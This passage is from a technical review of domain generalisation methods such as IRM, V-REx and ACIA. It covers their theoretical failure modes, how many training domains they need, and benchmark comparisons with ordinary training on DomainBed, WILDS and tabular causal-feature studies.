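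The gains were smaller on real images. Adapting raised SFB's accuracy by two to three points in each PACS domain. On sketches, where ACTIR had done worse than ERM, SFB reached 71.8%, but most of its lead came from its stable predictor, which scored 69.7% before adapting. On Camelyon17, SFB scored 89.8% before adapting and 90.3% after, about the same as the 90.2% of well-tuned ERM and IRM. Eastwood and colleagues argue that SFB can be expected to help only where enforcing stability helps, for example where IRM does better than ERM.

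## How many training domains are needed, and when do the methods fail?

IRM and class-conditional matching can reject an unstable factor only if the training domains show that it is unstable. With data from two or three hospitals, some combination of stain, brightness and other unstable factors may predict the label equally well at all of them. In a linear model, IRM needs more training domains than there are unstable factors. With nonlinear representations, no fixed number of domains is enough unless they roughly cover the conditions under which people will use the predictor.

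### A model with stable and unstable factors

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed IRM in a model where each domain e generates its data as follows:

1. Draw the label y, which is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise.
2. Draw the stable factors z_s from a Gaussian distribution centred on yμ_s, with variance σ_s² for each factor.
3. Draw the unstable factors z_u from a Gaussian distribution centred on yμₑ, with variance σₑ² for each factor.
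4. Mix all the factors into the input, x = g(z_s, z_u).

Only μₑ and σₑ differ between domains. The function g never maps two different sets of factors to the same input, so in principle one can recover the factors from x. Since η is the same in every domain, IRM cannot fail here because of changing class frequencies. Rosenfeld and colleagues also assume unlimited data from each training domain, so any failure comes from the objective, not from sampling error.

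They compare IRM's solution with the optimal invariant predictor, which makes the best use of the stable factors and ignores the unstable ones. Its logit is

(2/σ_s²) μ_s·z_s + log(η/(1 − η)).

This is a logistic regression with the same weights in every domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that we could therefore equally well interpret the model as one where the stable factors cause the label.

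### Counting constraints in the linear case

A small example shows how IRM can go wrong when g is linear. Suppose there is one stable factor z_s, centred on y, and two unstable factors, u₁ and u₂. All variances are 1, and both classes are equally common. The table gives the centres of the unstable factors for y = +1, and the signs are reversed for y = −1.

| Domain | Centre of u₁ | Centre of u₂ | Centre of u₁ + u₂ |
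|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Training 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Test | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The best weight for u₁ is 4 in the first training domain and 2 in the second, so IRM would reject u₁, and it would reject u₂ for the same reason. But the sum u₁ + u₂ has the same distribution within each class in both training domains. On the representation φ(x) = (z_s, u₁ + u₂), the best logit in both domains is

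2z_s + 3(u₁ + u₂).

This predictor satisfies IRM's condition and is wrong for only 1.0% of the training examples, compared with 15.9% for the optimal invariant predictor, so IRM will select it instead. In the test domain, the predictor that uses the sum is wrong 93% of the time.

Other criteria do no better here. The sum passes a test of class-conditional invariance, and the predictor has the same risk in both training domains, so it also satisfies the V-REx criterion. Besides their results for IRM, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove similar ones for V-REx and several other alternatives.

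A third training domain can expose the problem. A combination p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ passes only if its centre is the same in every training domain. If the third domain has its centres at 1 and 1, this requires

2p₁ + p₂ = p₁ + 2p₂ = p₁ + p₂,

and the only solution is p₁ = p₂ = 0. A third domain with centres at 3 and 0 would not help, because they also add up to 3.

In general, m training domains give m − 1 equations, and d unstable factors give d unknown weights, so a nonzero solution exists whenever m ≤ d. For linear mixing and linear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that if m > d, then under mild conditions every representation that satisfies IRM's condition and has a nonzero optimal predictor ignores the unstable factors. They also prove that if m ≤ d and the centres are linearly independent, some representation that uses unstable factors satisfies the condition and has a lower risk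 than the optimal invariant predictor.

A predictor can even satisfy the condition, use no stable factors and still make fewer training errors than the invariant one. In the example, u₁ + u₂ alone gives an error of 1.7%. In the toy cases Rosenfeld and colleagues examined, such predictors remained possible until the number of domains reached roughly the number of unstable factors minus the number of stable ones.

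Arjovsky and colleagues had earlier shown that d_x − r + d_x/r domains are sufficient, where d_x is the number of input dimensions and r is the rank of the representation (how many independent features it has). For an image with 10,000 pixel values and a representation of rank 10, this is 10,990 domains. The newer bound depends only on the unstable factors, but it is still hard to meet. In this model, Camelyon17's three training hospitals would be enough for at most two unstable factors.

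One should count only the directions in which future domains might differ. If the centres of u₁ and u₂ add up to 3 at every hospital that will ever use the predictor, the sum is a stable factor and the predictor can safely use it. We cannot tell from the training data whether the sum will be 3 at future hospitals.

### Nonlinear representations

With nonlinear representations, counting equations no longer works, because φ can treat different regions of the input space differently. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that takes advantage of this:

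1. Draw a ball around the centre of the unstable factors for each class in each training domain, large enough to contain almost all of the training data.
2. If an input's unstable factors lie inside one of the balls, let φ output only the stable factors.
3. If they lie outside all the balls, let φ output the unstable factors as well.
4. Place the predictor that ERM would learn on top of φ.

Inside the balls, the result is identical to the optimal invariant predictor. Outside them, it is identical to ERM.

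Suppose there are 100 unstable factors, each with variance 1. The squared distance of an input from its centre is then the sum of 100 squares that average 1, so a typical distance is 10. If the balls have radius 14.1, then by the theorem fewer than four in a million training inputs lie outside them. IRMv1's penalty depends on the square of this fraction, so it is close to zero. At a new hospital whose centres are 20 away from all the old ones, a typical input is about √(20² + 10²) = 22.4 away from the nearest old centre. Almost every input is therefore outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the unstable factors are also associated strongly enough with the label in the opposite direction, the predictor's error can exceed 97%.

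The fraction of training data outside the balls shrinks exponentially as the number of unstable factors grows, so distinguishing this predictor from the invariant one could take exponentially many training examples.

The theorem proves that such a representation exists, but not that training a neural network would find it, and training might not favour such an odd rule. The construction also relies on domains that barely overlap, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) note in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* Still, the theorem shows that a low penalty in the training domains gives no general guarantee unless one also restricts φ or assumes that the training domains cover the new ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ERM could be expected to do just as well if the training domains do cover the new ones.

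### Where IRMv1 differs from IRM

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that adding training domains may not fix. They used the two-bit model, in which X₁ represents a digit's shape and X₂ its colour. In their example, X₁ differs from the label 10% of the time in every domain, while X₂ differs from it 20% of the time in the first training domain and 25% in the second.

IRMv1 tests a predictor only by multiplying all its outputs by a number close to 1. Let a be the output when both bits are +1, and b the output when X₁ = +1 and X₂ = −1, and suppose that reversing both bits reverses the output. If X₂ disagrees with the label with probability β, then for squared error the penalty is zero when

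(0.9 − 0.8β)a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)b² = (0.9 − β)a + (β − 0.1)b.

For this to hold at two different values of β, the terms with β and those without it must balance separately:

0.8(a² − b²) = a − b,

0.9a² + 0.1b² = 0.9a − 0.1b.

The first of these equations holds if a = b, and the second then gives a = b = 0 or a = b = 0.8. The predictor with a = b = 0 always outputs zero, and the one with a = b = 0.8 is the predictor that IRM should find, which ignores colour. But the first equation also holds if a + b = 1.25, which gives two more solutions. In one of them, a is about 0.96 and b is about 0.29, so the output depends heavily on colour.

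| Input | IRM | IRMv1, λ → ∞ | ERM | Mean label, training 1 | Mean label, training 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = +1, X₂ = +1 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| X₁ = +1, X₂ = −1 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

IRMv1's output is too high for the first kind of input and too low for the second, and the two errors cancel in the derivative. The full IRM condition compares the mean label for each value of φ(x), so this predictor would fail it. IRMv1 selects this predictor over the invariant one because it has a lower training loss.

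| Domain | How often X₂ disagrees with the label | IRM | IRMv1, λ → ∞ | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 20% | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Training 2 | 25% | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Test | 90% | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

The numbers in the last three columns are half the mean squared error. In the test domain, IRMv1 does worse than ERM. Raising λ makes IRMv1 do even worse, because the predictor moves steadily from ERM's solution towards one that relies more on colour. The unwanted solution satisfies the equation for every β, so more domains of the same kind cannot exclude it. IRMv1 would switch to the invariant predictor only if, on average across the training domains, X₂ disagreed with the label between about 29% and 71% of the time.

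The practical harm is limited in this example because all three predictors' outputs have the same sign as X₁. They therefore all classify 90% of the test examples correctly and differ only in their confidence.

Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on coloured digits, with less clear-cut results than the theory. With the original disagreement rates, IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ERM across random training settings. With the rates from the counterexample, the two performed about the same. IRMv1 fell further behind when the network processed shape and colour separately, as in the two-bit model. Kamath and colleagues also point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRMv1's settings partly by accuracy in the test domain. Choosing them by the training objective instead produced a model with a higher test loss than always predicting zero, even on the original task.

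### When two domains are enough

Kamath and colleagues also prove a result that seems to contradict the need for more domains than unstable factors. They assume that the inputs and labels have finitely many possible values, and that the domains come from a family whose probabilities depend analytically on some parameters. (An analytic function's values on any small interval determine it everywhere.) Under these assumptions, almost any two domains are enough for the full IRM condition to identify every predictor that is invariant across the whole family.

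This is because a finite set of inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, and an unstable grouping would pass in both domains only by coincidence. The Gaussian example allows infinitely many combinations of u₁ and u₂, so the coincidence always occurs for some combination. If the set of inputs is infinite, the theorem needs a whole range of training domains instead of two. It also needs such a range for IRMv1's weaker condition, even if the set is finite. If the probabilities merely vary continuously, even infinitely many training domains may not be enough, because the probabilities can vary differently outside the range seen in training.

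Identifying all the invariant predictors does not guarantee that IRM will choose the best one. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, both 0.3X₁ and 0.3X₂ are invariant. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every domain, while the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ differs between domains. If θ is negative in every training domain, IRM chooses 0.3X₂, whose loss can rise to nearly 0.50 in other domains. One could prevent this by requiring the joint distribution of φ(X) and Y to be the same in every domain, but no representation can meet that requirement if class frequencies differ between domains.

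### How many examples does each domain need?

All the results so far assume that the distribution in each training domain is known exactly. In a finite sample, even a stable factor has a slightly different relationship to the label in each domain, so it may fail a strict condition. Kamath and colleagues imitated sampling error by slightly changing how often X₁ and X₂ disagreed with the label. The rates for X₁ in three domains became 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% instead of 25%, and those for X₂ changed by at most half a percentage point. Enforcing IRMv1's condition exactly had found the invariant predictor before the change, but afterwards only the predictor that always outputs zero satisfied the condition. In practice, λ should therefore be finite and should grow only as the sample grows.

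Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, account for sampling error by allowing a penalty of up to a small number ε. They calculate how many examples are enough to find a good predictor among H candidates with probability at least 1 − δ. This number also depends on L, a bound on the loss, L′, a bound on its derivative, and ν, the permitted excess risk.

Under covariate shift, ERM needs

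(8L²/ν²) log(2H/δ)

examples in total, and IRM needs the larger of

(8L²/ν²) log(4H/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²) log(2/δ).

When H is large, the first term is usually larger, so the difference between the methods is small. For example, with a million candidates and δ = 0.05, IRM needs about 4% more examples than ERM. Both methods approach the same predictor, so IRM has no advantage. Ahuja and colleagues think many datasets of human-labelled images may be like this.

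The comparison changes if the input also contains an unstable effect of the label, or a feature that shares a hidden cause with it. ERM then relies on the unstable feature however much data it has. With

(16L′⁴/ε²) log(2H/δ)

examples, IRM finds parameters within a distance of √ε of the right ones. To halve this distance, one must divide ε by four, which takes 16 times as many examples.

This guarantee requires a linear or polynomial relationship between the stable factors and the label, a set of candidates that includes the right answer, and training domains that differ enough. The number of domains must grow like nᵖ, where n is the number of input dimensions and p is the degree of the polynomial. Ten inputs and a quadratic relationship would require on the order of 100 domains. The result therefore favours IRM on the number of examples needed, but IRM still needs many domains. The result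 also does not contradict the two-bit counterexample, because Ahuja and colleagues assume that independent noise is added to the label, which is different from flipping the label at random.

The guarantee applies to a setting where the stable factors cause the label and the label causes only the unstable one, as in Coloured MNIST. It therefore does not cover a purely anticausal task in which class frequencies change.

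Experiments compared IRM and ERM on four versions of Coloured MNIST, with samples of 1,000 to 60,000 images. The two methods did about equally well when the colours came from biased selection, which is a covariate shift. IRM did better in the other three versions. But when a hidden common cause linked colour and label, IRM's error was still 45%, only slightly better than guessing, compared with 70% for ERM.

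### Getting more information from each domain

A method may need fewer domains if it compares more than the best predictor in each. Suppose that in the Gaussian example u₁ and u₂ are independent within each class in the first training domain, but have a correlation of 0.5 in the second. The variance of u₁ + u₂ is then 2 in the first domain and 3 in the second, so a method that matches whole class-conditional distributions would reject the sum. It would also reject every other combination, because none has both the same centre and the same variance in the two domains. IRM can still go wrong, because the best weight for u₁ + 2.55u₂ is about 1.21 in both domains, where the differences in centre and variance offset each other.

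Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) use this kind of information in *Iterative Feature Matching*. Their algorithm matches the class-conditional distributions of the representation in several rounds and discards more unstable directions in each. In a variant of Rosenfeld's Gaussian model, they prove that ERM and IRM need a number of domains proportional to d, the number of unstable factors, while their algorithm needs a number proportional to log d. An increase from a thousand unstable factors to a million would then only double the number of domains their algorithm needs. This is the most encouraging theoretical result for class-conditional matching, but it depends on the Gaussian model and on sufficient variation in the unstable factors. It also requires the stable factors to have the same distribution within each class across domains, so it would not apply to the screening programme that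 catches tumours while they are small.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) ask which conditions are necessary, and which are sufficient, for a predictor to be optimal in every domain. They assume that the stable factors cause the label, that the input contains as much information about the label as those factors do, and that the training domains together include every value of the stable factors.

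Two conditions are then necessary:

- The predictor must be optimal in every training domain.
- The representation must keep all the information about the stable factors that the input contains. It may keep other information too.

If the predictor is optimal in every training domain, any one of three additional conditions guarantees that it is optimal everywhere:

- The representation depends only on the stable factors.
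- The training domains together contain every combination of stable and unstable values.
- The predictor remains optimal under every alteration of the inputs that leaves the stable factors unchanged.

Nobody can verify the additional conditions with only a few domains. For instance, 20 unstable factors with two values each have more than a million combinations, and each combination would have to occur with every value of the stable factors. Vuong and colleagues argue that methods fail because they push towards one of the sufficient conditions in a way that violates a necessary one. For example, matching the distribution of φ(x) when class frequencies differ forces errors in the training domains. Similarly, altering an image may remove the information that defines its label, such as the colour of a traffic light.

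They illustrate the second kind of damage with an experiment on an information bottleneck, a penalty on how much φ(x) reveals about x. They trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons from PACS and tested on sketches. Increasing the penalty's weight from 1 to 100 lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 44.1%. The network had probably discarded information about shape that it needed only for the sketches.

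Their own method matches representations only among inputs for which the model predicts similar label probabilities, so that differences in class frequencies do less harm. Its average accuracy on five image collections was 64.6%, compared with 63.3% for ERM and 62.0% for class-conditional adversarial training. This is weak support for the explanation, since many other changes to training can shift accuracy by a point or two.

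The necessary conditions do not fully apply to anticausal tasks. In Vuong and colleagues' model, the unstable factors add no information about the label once the stable ones are known. When the label also has unstable effects, as in Coloured MNIST, those effects do add information. The best predictor in each training domain then uses them, so no single predictor is optimal in all of them, and an invariant predictor has to violate the first condition. The second condition remains a sensible requirement, because a representation that has lost part of a stable factor cannot support the best invariant predictor.

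### Can one recover the factors themselves?

A more ambitious approach is to reconstruct the latent factors from the inputs and then select the stable ones. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, propose a method with three phases:

1. Train a generative model that explains the inputs through latent factors whose distribution depends on the label and the domain.
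2. Find the factors that cause the label. Two causes of the same label normally become more dependent on each other once the label is known, so the method looks for pairs that behave in this way.
3. Train a predictor on these causes alone. For a new input, search for the factors that best reproduce it, then apply the predictor.

Without further assumptions, very different sets of factors can explain the same inputs equally well. Lu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, their model recovers the true factors up to their order and a simple transformation of each. The proof requires that the function from factors to inputs is the same in every domain and never maps different factors to the same input. It also requires that there are no hidden confounders and that, given the label and the domain, the factors follow a distribution from the exponential family, a broad class that includes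 the Gaussian.

The domains must also vary enough. The theorem uses at least two statistics to describe each factor, so n factors require at least 2n + 1 combinations of label and domain with suitably different distributions. Ten latent factors and two classes would require at least 11 training domains. This guarantee differs from Rosenfeld's, but the number of domains needed again grows with the number of factors.

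In a purely anticausal task, no factor causes the label, so the second phase finds nothing. The method discards the stable effects of a disease together with the unstable ones. One could instead keep the recovered factors whose distribution given the label is the same in every domain. The recovery theorem might support such a method, but Lu and colleagues' guarantee for new domains covers only predictors based on causes.

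The first experiments show a large gap between the guarantee and practice. Lu and colleagues passed two latent factors through a random neural network, with 1,000 examples from each of two training domains. In a strongly shifted test domain, their method had a mean squared error of 28, compared with 150 for IRM and 221 for ERM. But the label had mean 0 and variance 1, so always predicting 0 would have an error of 1. When the inputs were linear functions of the factors, ERM and IRM had almost no error, while the new method's error was about 1, no better than always predicting 0.

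### Anti-causal invariant abstractions

*Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2025) introduces anti-causal invariant abstractions (ACIA), a method for the anticausal case in which the label and the domain both influence the input, Y → X ← E. The method learns two levels of representation. The low-level one, φ_L, is meant to capture everything about how the label and the domain produce the input, including the effects of a hospital's equipment. The high-level one, φ_H, takes φ_L(x) as its input and should keep only what is stable across domains, so that φ_H(φ_L(X)) is independent of E given Y.

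The theory describes each domain by a kernel, a function that gives the probability of any event given the relevant causes. An intervention replaces one kernel with another. It can be perfect, as defined earlier, or imperfect, which means it only changes how a variable depends on its causes. For example, a laboratory makes an imperfect intervention if it adopts a new staining procedure but still adjusts it to each sample.

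For training, ACIA minimises the largest value over the domains of

Rₑ + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂,

where Rₑ is the risk in domain e. R₁ compares the average high-level representation in each pair of domains, after averaging over the labels with the same weights in both. R₂ compares the expected label given the representation with the expected label under an intervention on Y.

R₁ can be zero even when the independence it is meant to enforce does not hold. It compares only averages, so it misses differences between domains in the spread of the representation. It also averages over the classes before comparing, so differences within each class can cancel. If the representation is 1 higher at one hospital than at another among ill people, and 1 lower among healthy people, R₁ is zero when both classes have equal weight, although neither class has the same distribution at the two hospitals.

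Behnam and Wang also derive a bound on the gap in performance between training domains and new ones. To apply it, one has to check that φ_L is invariant across domains given the label, that φ_H(φ_L(X)) is independent of the domain given the label, and that the new domain's distribution is not too far from the training distributions. The first condition is hard to reconcile with the purpose of φ_L, which is to retain the influence of the domain. Nobody can check the third without data from the new domain. Therefore, neither the bound nor a low IRMv1 penalty guarantees success at an unknown hospital.

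The experiments report very high accuracy:

| Method | Coloured MNIST | Rotated MNIST | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 85.0% | 85.5% | 52.0% |
| V-REx | 95.5% | 93.5% | 54.5% |
| ACTIR | 78.5% | 72.0% | 60.5% |
| ACIA | 99.2% | 99.1% | 84.4% |

This version of Coloured MNIST must differ from the original, where random label flips limit any invariant predictor to 75% accuracy. The result therefore does not show that ACIA solves the original problem, which made IRM known.

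The Camelyon17 figures are harder to interpret. The paper gives ACIA's accuracy as 84.4% in its introduction and results table, but as 87.0% in its discussion of that table. Two other methods have identical results on all four measures, including an accuracy of 39.0%, which is worse than guessing on a dataset with balanced classes. ACTIR's 60.5% and IRM's 52.0% are far below the 77.7% and 90.2% they reached in the experiments described earlier. The comparison omits ERM, which matched IRM's 90.2% in those experiments. If the test conditions were similar, ACIA did worse than well-tuned ERM.

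Two of the paper's other measures, for invariance and for robustness to interventions, correspond to the penalties R₁ and R₂, so ACIA's good scores on them show mainly that training reduced those penalties. An independent test would need well-tuned baselines, several new domains, and a measure other than the training penalties of whether φ_H(φ_L(X)) is independent of the domain within each class.

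## Do these methods beat ordinary training on real data?

On real images and patient records, methods designed for new domains have seldom beaten well-tuned ERM by a clear margin. The methods may not work as intended, or the usual benchmarks may contain few of the shifts they are meant to handle. ERM may also already learn the stable factors and only give them the wrong weights.

### DomainBed

By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of methods but tested them on different datasets, with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore built a test bed, DomainBed, and ran ERM and eight other methods on seven image datasets under the same conditions. Two datasets were artificial (coloured and rotated digits). The other five included PACS, VLCS and Terra Incognita, which contains photographs of wild animals and treats each camera location as a domain.

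For each dataset, "In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" hid one domain, trained on the rest and measured accuracy on the hidden one, until every domain had been hidden once. Each time, it tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the weight of the penalty. It repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, because a method can look good when its search finds lucky settings. In total, it trained 45,900 networks.

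ERM did better than the best published results they found on four datasets. On PACS, for example, it reached 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method. They suspect that this was due to a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, and acknowledge that other methods might improve with the same help. When every method had that help, these were the average accuracies over the seven datasets, for three ways of choosing the settings:

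| Method | Validation on training domains | Leaving one domain out | Validation on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Worst-case training | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| Matching means and covariances of φ(x) | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Adversarial matching | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| Adversarial matching within classes | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

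No method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point, however the settings were chosen. These figures date from 2020 and come from networks that are small by current standards, so they matter today mainly because they started the debate.

An average over such different datasets can also depend heavily on one of them. IRM's small lead in the last column comes entirely from Coloured MNIST, where IRM reached 70.2% and ERM reached 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM's average is 1.8 points below ERM's.

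### Choosing settings without data from the new domain

Engineers normally hold back some data and choose the settings that give the highest accuracy on it. In domain generalisation, the held-back data can't come from the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules:

1. Hold back a fifth of each training domain and choose the settings with the highest accuracy on the pooled held-back data. This assumes that the new domain resembles the training domains.
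2. Leave out each training domain in turn, choose the settings with the highest average accuracy on the domains left out, and retrain on all of them. This assumes that all domains are random draws from one population of domains.
3. Choose the settings with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the test domain. This is not a valid way to run a benchmark, but it shows what better choices might achieve. They allowed only one look at the test domain per combination of settings.

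The first rule can select the kind of predictor that an invariance method is meant to avoid. In the original Coloured MNIST, a predictor based on colour is right for 85% of held-back training images, and one based on shape is right for 75%. If the search produces both, the colour predictor will have the higher validation accuracy and be chosen. Leaving one domain out does not help here either, because the colour predictor is right for 80% of the images in one training domain and 90% in the other.

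The DomainBed results fit this explanation. IRM and ERM were about equally accurate on Coloured MNIST under the first rule (51.8% and 52.0%) and under the second (36.3% and 34.2%). IRM had a clear advantage only when the settings were chosen with labels from the test domain, and a hospital without new data would not have those labels.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalisation method is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its settings. One option is to choose the settings whose predictor best satisfies the intended invariance. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that selecting models by measures of conditional independence worked better than selecting by validation accuracy. On real datasets, the paper's method was about as accurate as its competitors on average but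 had the highest accuracy in the worst domain. Worst-domain accuracy is closer to what the theory aims for, but with few test domains it depends heavily on which ones the benchmark includes.

### Later comparisons

WILDS, the collection that includes Camelyon17, gave similar results. Wang and Veitch cite both DomainBed and WILDS when they say that every family of invariance methods helps in some situations but none consistently beats ERM. They also cite a 2021 study by Wiles and colleagues as evidence that data augmentation sometimes helps. In 2025 Vuong and colleagues reached the same conclusion about invariance methods, citing several other comparisons in which settings were chosen fairly.

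Vuong and colleagues do name one group of methods that beats ERM by a large margin. Ensembles combine the predictions of several networks, and a variant that takes less compute, such as the well-known SWAD, averages a single network's weights from different points in training. These methods are not designed to remove unstable factors, but Vuong and colleagues argue that they help a model preserve all the information in the input about the stable ones, which is the second of their necessary conditions. This is plausible, since one network may learn a feature that another misses, but averaging can also improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to causes.

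Clinical data provide a harder test of the invariance methods. In one set of experiments, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to the data and reversed them in the test domain, which is the kind of shift the methods are meant to handle. Domain generalisation methods beat ERM significantly only when the correlation was extreme. ERM then relied on it completely and did worse than chance in the test domain. Even then, the domain generalisation methods were far less accurate than a model trained on data without the added correlation.

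Differences in noise between real domains may be one reason. In *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024) add noise of different strengths to the inputs of two training domains and find that IRMv1 and V-REx with very large penalties then predict zero for every input.

### Do causal features work better in new domains?

With images, it is hard to tell whether a method has failed to find the stable factors, or has found them but performed no better. This is easier to check with tables of personal data, because every feature has a name. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used 16 prediction tasks on tables like these, from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In one task, a model predicts whether someone has been diagnosed with diabetes, and the domains are racial groups.

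For each task, they sorted the features with the help of published research:

- Causal features almost certainly affect the label, and it is hard to argue that the label affects them. For diabetes, these include education and former smoking.
- Arguably causal features include all the causal ones and others that plausibly affect the label, even if the label may also affect them. Obesity and diet are examples.
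- Anticausal features are almost certainly effects of the label, such as high blood pressure and heart disease. Only five tasks had features of this kind.

Of the 25 features in the diabetes data, four are causal, 17 are arguably causal (including those four) and six are anticausal. Nastl and Hardt trained many types of model on each set of features and chose each model's settings by validation accuracy in the training domains.

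In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both old and new domains, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features also did better than models with only the strictly causal ones in all 16 tasks. In seven tasks, models with only causal features often predicted little more than the most common label.

In seven tasks, models with all the features lost significantly less accuracy in a new domain than models with only the causal features. The causal features had the smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where the model predicted the most common label. A constant prediction is perfectly invariant, so a small drop means little unless the model is also reasonably accurate.

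On their own, the anticausal features did no better than a constant prediction in the training domains in any of the five tasks, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domains. Yet adding them to the causal or arguably causal features raised accuracy in new domains in all five tasks. Effects of the label can therefore be useful in combination with its causes, as in the earlier example of smoking and a symptom. We can't tell from this result whether these effects were stable, because a feature that shifts somewhat can still help.

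Nastl and Hardt tested IRM, V-REx and three other causal methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains. None of the five methods improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction was applicable to six tasks and identified causes in only one of them.

### Are the features mislabelled, or the shifts too mild?

Nastl and Hardt expected to have misclassified some features as causal or non-causal, so they also removed each causal feature in turn, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features per task. Using all the features remained the best choice, with exceptions only in the task of predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. In that task, leaving out the skill that the question tests improved accuracy in the new domain, although this skill is clearly a cause of the label. These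 checks are strong evidence that misclassifying a single feature does not explain the result. They can't rule out hidden confounders, because no subset of the features includes a cause that nobody recorded.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, examined three of the tasks where causal features did worst by comparison. They found that many of the features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, had the largest concept shifts, which are changes in a feature's relationship with the label. Many of the non-causal features hardly shifted. Since a causal mechanism should be stable, they conclude that either the features were misclassified or there are unmeasured confounders. In both cases, a model with all the features could use stable information that the causal model lacked.

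This criticism is compatible with Nastl and Hardt's own conclusion that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs. They don't dispute the theory itself. An engineer with a similar table will probably lose accuracy by using only the supposed causes, whether those features are the wrong ones or a hidden variable disturbs the right ones.

Machlanski and colleagues also give an artificial example where causal features win. The label is

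y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features, and s is 1 in training. In one test domain s is still 1, and in the other it is −1. The model with all the features is more accurate in the first, and the model with x alone in the second.

We can calculate how large the shift has to be. Suppose x and r are independent with mean zero, and the noise and b·r both have variance 1. The model with all the features learns to predict ax + b·r, so its expected squared error in a new domain is 1 + (1 − s)². The model with x alone has an expected squared error of 1 + s².

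| s in the new domain | Error with all features | Error with x alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

Discarding r helps only if its association with the label loses more than half its strength. Nastl and Hardt likewise found, in their own artificial data, that causal features give the best accuracy only after a strong shift. The formula also doesn't specify why r is unstable. If it were read as a structural equation, r would be a cause of y whose effect changes sign. The example therefore shows the harm of relying on unstable features, whether or not they are causes.

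Nastl and Hardt suggest that ordinary models may do well because the domains are reweighted versions of one another. If so, they argue, the best classifier in one domain is also the best in the rest. This is true if the weights depend only on the inputs, because p(y|x) then stays the same. But weights that depend on the label can change the best prediction, as they did in the earlier example when the disease became rarer. The explanation therefore fits covariate shift better than an anticausal task with changing class frequencies.

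The study therefore gives good evidence against restricting a model to features that experts consider causes. Machlanski and colleagues point out that this restriction throws away important information when the task is to predict an illness from its symptoms. These tasks do not show whether it is possible to identify the stable effects of a label, or whether using only those effects would help.

### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

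An invariance method can beat ordinary training only if some feature is useful in the training data but misleading in the test domain. Sheth and colleagues distinguish correlation shift, where a feature's relationship with the label changes, from diversity shift, where the new domain simply looks different. A change from photographs of horses to sketches of horses is mostly a diversity shift, because being a sketch does not make an image more likely to show a horse.

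*Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) similarly argues that in standard domain generalisation benchmarks, the features specific to a domain are not correlated with the classes. Accuracy may therefore fall because a familiar style is missing, even if the model never used that style to tell the classes apart. According to *Spawrious* (2023), the satellite images in WILDS have different class frequencies in African and non-African regions, but the test images come from later years and do not reverse this association. Coloured MNIST contains both a spurious correlation and a new domain, but its images are too simple to represent real backgrounds.

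Many benchmarks also show a pattern called accuracy on the line, where models that are more accurate in the training domains are also more accurate in new ones. If models gained their training accuracy from unstable features that hurt them in new domains, one would expect the opposite. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the pattern arises because the datasets lack shifts that make such features harmful. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on these features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined show the pattern.

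The coloured digits show how this can happen. A predictor based on shape is right 75% of the time. If colour is right 80% of the time in the test domain, a predictor based on colour is still more accurate, even though colour is less strongly associated with the label there than in training. Removing colour improves accuracy only in test domains where colour is right less than 75% of the time.

The pattern reverses on several real datasets, where Teney, Lin and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy in the training distribution had lower accuracy in a new one. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show that noisy data and irrelevant features together can be enough to break the usual relationship between the two accuracies. So harmful shifts do occur outside artificial examples, but it is unclear how common they are.

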